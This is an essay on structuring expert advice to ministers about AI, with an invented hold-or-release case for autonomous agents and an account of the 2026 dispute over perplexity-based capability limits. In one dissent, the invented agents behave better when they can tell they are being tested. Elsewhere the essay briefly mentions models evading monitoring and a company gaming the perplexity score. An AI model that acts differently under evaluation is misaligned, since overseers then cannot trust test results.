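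An AI model's developer may also have a stake in the advice. A committee advising on limits for a company's models could easily use one of those models to summarise the evidence, and the committee's register of interests would show no conflict. The committee should at least compare summaries from two developers' systems and tell readers which systems it used. The UN panel names the three people who gave it editing and drafting support. A committee that drafts with AI could similarly name the model, identify the passages it drafted, and keep the instructions given to it in the audit trail.

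Committees can also use AI to look for hidden value judgments. They could ask it to summarize the same studies twice, once for a minister who most fears needless restrictions and once for a minister who most fears acting too late. Where the summaries differ in what they include or how they describe it, a member should choose the wording and record why. This would not reveal a bias that both summaries share, so members still need to read some of the studies themselves.

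The UN panel warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the result. It suggests giving people the tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgment. For an advisory body, those tasks include choosing the options, setting the evidential thresholds and writing the value premises, while an AI system can check the arithmetic.

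## A worked example of advice on an AI decision

Suppose a new class of AI agents can work for days without supervision. Hospitals want to use them to follow up on overlooked test results, but criminals could use them to attack power grids. A minister asks her advisory committee of eleven experts whether to delay the agents' release by six months. The case and all its figures are invented.

### When is the hold worth it?

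Let C be the cost of the hold, p the probability that the agents will cause a serious incident without it, and H the harm from such an incident. If the hold removes the risk completely, it costs C for certain and prevents an average loss of p × H. It is worth it when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as:

H ÷ C > 1 ÷ p

The committee's central estimate of p is 2%, so the switch point is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. The minister should hold the agents back if she thinks an incident would be more than 50 times as bad as the hold. But the members' estimates run from 0.5% to 4%, so the switch point could be anywhere from 200 down to 25.

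The committee should average its members' estimates and calculate the switch point from that average, rather than average those switch points. If three members say 0.5%, 2% and 4%, their average is about 2.2%, which gives a switch point of 46. Averaging their individual switch points of 200, 50 and 25 gives 92, because the most optimistic member's figure dominates the average. That makes the hold look only half as attractive.

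The hold may also remove only part of the risk. If it removes half, it prevents half the average loss, and the switch point at 2% doubles to 100. A hold that only postpones an incident removes none of the risk, so p has to cover the whole time people will use the agents. If the committee counted only incidents in the next two years, a six-month hold would seem to remove a quarter of the risk simply because it takes up a quarter of that period.

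Few ministers could say whether an incident would be 100 times as bad as a hold. The committee can make the question easier by estimating lives and money separately. For example, it might estimate that an average incident would kill 2,000 people and do £6 billion of damage, while the hold would cost businesses £150 million and ten patients would die because hospitals had to wait for the agents.

If the risk is 2%, a hold that removes half of it prevents 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 deaths on average and 0.01 × £6 billion = £60 million of damage. Allowing for the ten patients, it saves ten lives and costs £90 million, or £9 million per life. The minister can compare that with what her government spends per life saved elsewhere.

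| Chance of an incident | Share of risk removed | Switch point for H ÷ C | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 200 | No lives saved overall |
| 2% | All | 50 | £1 million |
| 4% | All | 25 | Saves money as well as lives |
| 0.5% | Half | 400 | More deaths than without the hold |
| 2% | Half | 100 | £9 million |
| 4% | Half | 50 | £1 million |

### Sorting the inputs

| Input | Professional basis | Value premise |
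|---|---|---|
| What counts as serious | How likely incidents of each size are | Where to draw the line |
| Probability of an incident | Tests, past incidents and expert estimates | Little, once someone has drawn the line |
| Share of risk removed | What developers could repair in six months | Little |
| Harm from an incident | Deaths and damage | How much money to give up to save a life |
| Cost of the hold | Lost output and delayed treatment | Whether one company's loss counts if a rival gains |
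| Later generations | The chance that an incident does lasting damage | Whether people not yet born count, and how much |
| Attitude to risk | None | Whether to accept a worse average to avoid a disaster |

The definition of "serious" can change the reported probability without changing the danger. Suppose the committee sets the threshold at 100 deaths or £1 billion of damage, while another committee sets it lower and so includes a further 3% chance of an incident that kills about 20 people. The second committee would report a 5% chance instead of 2%, which sounds much worse, but the average number of deaths would rise only from 40 to 40.6.

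Counting future people can reverse the advice. Suppose one in 1,000 serious incidents would do lasting damage as bad as a million deaths among people not yet born. This adds the equivalent of 1,000 deaths to the average incident, so the cost per life saved falls from £9 million to £4.5 million. A minister who would pay £5 million to save a life should then release the agents if only living people count, but hold them back if future people count equally.

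Companies' experience is a poor guide to what the country would lose from a hold. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If OpenAI's customers went to a rival, the country as a whole may have lost little. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has postponed training the model by at least that long. But no hospital was waiting to use a model that did not yet exist, so that delay is weak evidence of what would be lost by holding back a finished one.

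Members should keep their own caution out of the probability. Roussos notes that even Douglas, who wants scientists to consider the consequences of error, holds that values must not replace evidence. Suppose a worried member reports 4% when she believes 2%, and the minister, who is just as worried, counts each death in an incident as two. The minister's doubling alone would lower the switch point from £9 million per life to £3 million. With the inflated probability it falls to about £430,000, and neither realises that both have allowed for the same worry.

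### A right that nobody may trade away

Suppose the government could release the agents now and scan everyone's conversations with them for signs of an attack. This would remove as much risk as the hold, cost £30 million and delay nobody's treatment. It beats both other options on the numbers. But the minister may believe that the government must not override people's right to private conversations without a warrant, whatever the benefit.

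The committee should record the right as a constraint, with its source, the options it rules out and what the committee would have recommended without it. Giving the right a very large weight instead would misrepresent the minister's view, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. With this record, the minister can see that if she chooses the hold over scanning, respecting the right costs £120 million and leads to ten more deaths, though she may still think it worth respecting.

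The committee should also ask whether the right has exceptions. Someone who would allow scanning to prevent a million deaths, but not to prevent 20, accepts a trade-off somewhere between those numbers, and the committee can record where. A right never to face any risk from government decisions could not constrain this decision, because people may die whether the minister releases the agents or holds them back.

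### The advice

The finished document can fit on one page. Like the forms that medical panels use, it keeps findings apart from judgments.

> **Question as asked.** "Should we hold back the new AI agents for six months?"
>
> **Findings.** If developers release the agents now, the chance of a serious incident is about 2%. Members' estimates run from 0.5% to 4% (low confidence). "Serious" means at least 100 deaths or £1 billion of damage in Britain. An average incident of this kind would kill about 2,000 people and do £6 billion of damage (low confidence). A hold would remove about half the risk, because developers could repair known weaknesses (moderate confidence). It would cost businesses £150 million, and about ten patients would die because of the delay (moderate confidence).
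>
> **Options.** (A) Release the agents now. (B) Hold them back for six months. We rejected releasing them only to hospitals, because developers cannot yet check who is using them. We rejected scanning all conversations because of the constraint on privacy below.
>
> **Value premises and their sources.**
>
> - A death in an incident counts the same as a death caused by delay. This is our own judgment.
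> - Only people alive now count. Our terms of reference require this.
> - The government may not scan private conversations without a warrant. You gave us this constraint. Without it we would have recommended scanning.
>
> **Conditional recommendation.** If you would accept a loss of more than £9 million to save one life, hold the agents back. Otherwise, release them.
>
> **Switch points.** The £9 million falls to £1 million if the chance of an incident is 4%, to £3 million if deaths in an incident count double, and to £4.5 million if future people count equally. If the chance is below 1%, the hold causes more deaths than it prevents.
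>
> **Dissent.** Two of our eleven members would hold the agents back. They put the chance of an incident at 4% because the agents behaved better when they could tell that we were testing them. Good results from a test that the agents could not detect would change these members' minds.
>
> **Minister's decision and reasons.** Option chosen: ______ Value premises changed: ______ Estimates disputed, and on what evidence: ______ What would reopen the decision: ______

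A neutral committee and an option-mapping committee could use the same estimates but would write a different key sentence.

| Type of advice | Key sentence | What the minister learns | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral advice | "The agents have about a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, and a hold would remove about half of that risk." | How likely the danger is and how well a hold would work | Whether removing one percentage point of risk justifies the cost |
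| Option map | "Releasing the agents leads to 40 deaths and £120 million of losses on average. Holding them back leads to 30 deaths and £210 million." | What each option costs in lives and money | How much she would pay to save ten lives |
| Conditional recommendation | "If you would accept a loss of more than £9 million to save one life, hold the agents back." | Which of her own values decides the matter | Whether she would accept that loss |

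The neutral sentence makes the risk sound small, because one percentage point does not look like 20 deaths. The option map corrects this, but a minister could read "40 deaths" as a forecast, when the committee estimates a 98% chance of no serious incident and a 2% chance of about 2,000 deaths. Her staff could calculate the £9 million from the map with one division. The conditional recommendation gives them that figure but leaves out the scale, so the £9 million could refer to ten lives or 10,000, and she needs the findings as well. If the committee had written only "We recommend release", she would not have learned that putting a different price on a life could reverse the advice.

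### The dispute over capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Much of the argument was about how to measure ability. A minister who follows it needs to treat how much ability to allow as a separate choice.

OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is typically one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so a lower score is better. Developers usually quote the logarithm of this score, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for things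 like solving problems.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He wants them to agree on limits and not to cross each one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

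Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supplied a value premise in *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it. Like the right to privacy in the invented case, this premise allows no trade-off. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This last claim is a prediction, and someone could reject it while caring just as much about control.

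Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also starts from human control, since he wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He disagrees mainly about the measure, calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, using figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

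| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable, because reinforcement learning improved o3 without changing its loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) makes a similar point using OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart.

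Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

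Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies' models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. If one model splits the word into two tokens and the other treats it as one, their losses per token are 0.6 and 1.2. The first company would reach a shared perplexity limit much sooner, even though its model predicts no better. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard.

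A company could also deliberately worsen its score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

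Even if perplexity scores were honest, models could still improve under a limit on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that the most advanced private models behave the same way, but if they do, a limit on perplexity would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. A minister who wanted to slow progress by at least half could not tell from this range whether the limit would be enough.

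All these criticisms belong to the professional basis. People who want a strict limit and people who want none could accept them all, and an advisory body could state them without taking a side. But the decision to use a flawed measure depends on values. Larsen and colleagues know the flaws and still favour the limit, because they think slowing down is urgent and expect companies to improve the standard later. Someone more worried about losing the benefits of AI could read the same analysis and prefer to wait for a better measure.

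Forecasts can suggest when companies would reach a given limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Starting from 0.8, the loss would reach 0.7 in about eight months at the recent rate, but in four and a half years at the old one. The acceleration might partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports this suggestion, from the philosopher Toby Ord, but doubts it.

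Showing that 0.7 is the right place to stop requires an estimate of what models could do at that level and how well people could monitor them, and a judgment about how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. A trend alone cannot show this. OpenAI has not proposed a figure, and Constantin reports that the company leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a harsh but fair description of its present effect, because the proposal restricts nobody until someone sets a figure.

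An advisory body could write:

> We advise against relying on perplexity alone, wherever you set the limit. If you would give up some benefits of more capable AI to be surer that people can monitor it, we recommend setting the first limit where current monitoring starts to fail. If you would not, we recommend requiring companies to report their scores and setting no limit yet.

Ministers should name the AI abilities that worry them before the experts choose a measure, much as Denver's policymakers said what a bullet should do before anyone rated the bullets. A minister who fears cyberattacks needs a different test from one who fears AI that improves itself. The experts should also include people outside OpenAI and Anthropic, because the choice of measure could decide which company has to stop first.

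### Where the format fails

The £9 million in the invented advice is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a 2% probability estimate in which the committee has low confidence. At 4% the figure is £1 million, and at 0.5% no price would justify the hold. Newspapers would probably quote the £9 million without the range.

The committee can check whether this matters for a particular minister. If she would pay up to £500,000 to save a life, she should release the agents whether p is 0.5%, 2% or 4%, so a better estimate would not help her. If she would pay up to £5 million, she should release them at 2% but hold them back at 4%. Her decision changes at 2.5%, so better evidence about p would help her.

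Sometimes nobody has a sound basis for any probability, as with the estimate that one incident in 1,000 would do lasting damage. If the true figure were one in 100, the cost per life saved would fall from £4.5 million to about £800,000, so a number that nobody can test would affect the result more than most of the others. An adviser who cannot defend such a number should leave it out of the calculation, describe the possibility in words, and state the probability at which it would change the advice.

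The minister could also compare the worst mistake she could make under each option. Suppose again that she would pay £5 million per life. If she holds the agents back and the chance of an incident is really 0.5%, she loses the equivalent of £160 million on average. If she releases them and the chance is really 4%, she loses £120 million. Release has the smaller worst mistake, so it is the choice that decision theorists say minimises maximum regret. She doesn't have to decide which probability is right to use this method, but she still needs a lowest and a highest figure. Caring most about the worst mistake is also a value premise, and the committee would have to add it to the list.

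That list can never be complete. The invented advice counts only deaths in Britain, but neither its list nor the table of inputs mentions this premise. If an incident would kill as many people abroad as in Britain, and their deaths count equally, the switch point falls from £9 million to £3 million. A list of every such premise would be too long for a minister to read, so a committee should put the few that could reverse its recommendation on the front page and the rest in an annex. Even then, British experts writing for a British minister might easily overlook deaths abroad.

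Some ministers will leave the last box empty because they don't want newspapers to report whether they value a life at £9 million. The committee could use a standard government figure, if there is one, so that the minister does not have to produce her own. If she says nothing, critics can still compare her decision with the published switch point. A minister who accepts the estimates and orders the hold has acted as if saving a life were worth more than £9 million. But she may have had another reason, such as pressure from an ally or a poll, which the calculation would not show. The committee should publish the empty box with the rest of the advice rather than fill it in for her.
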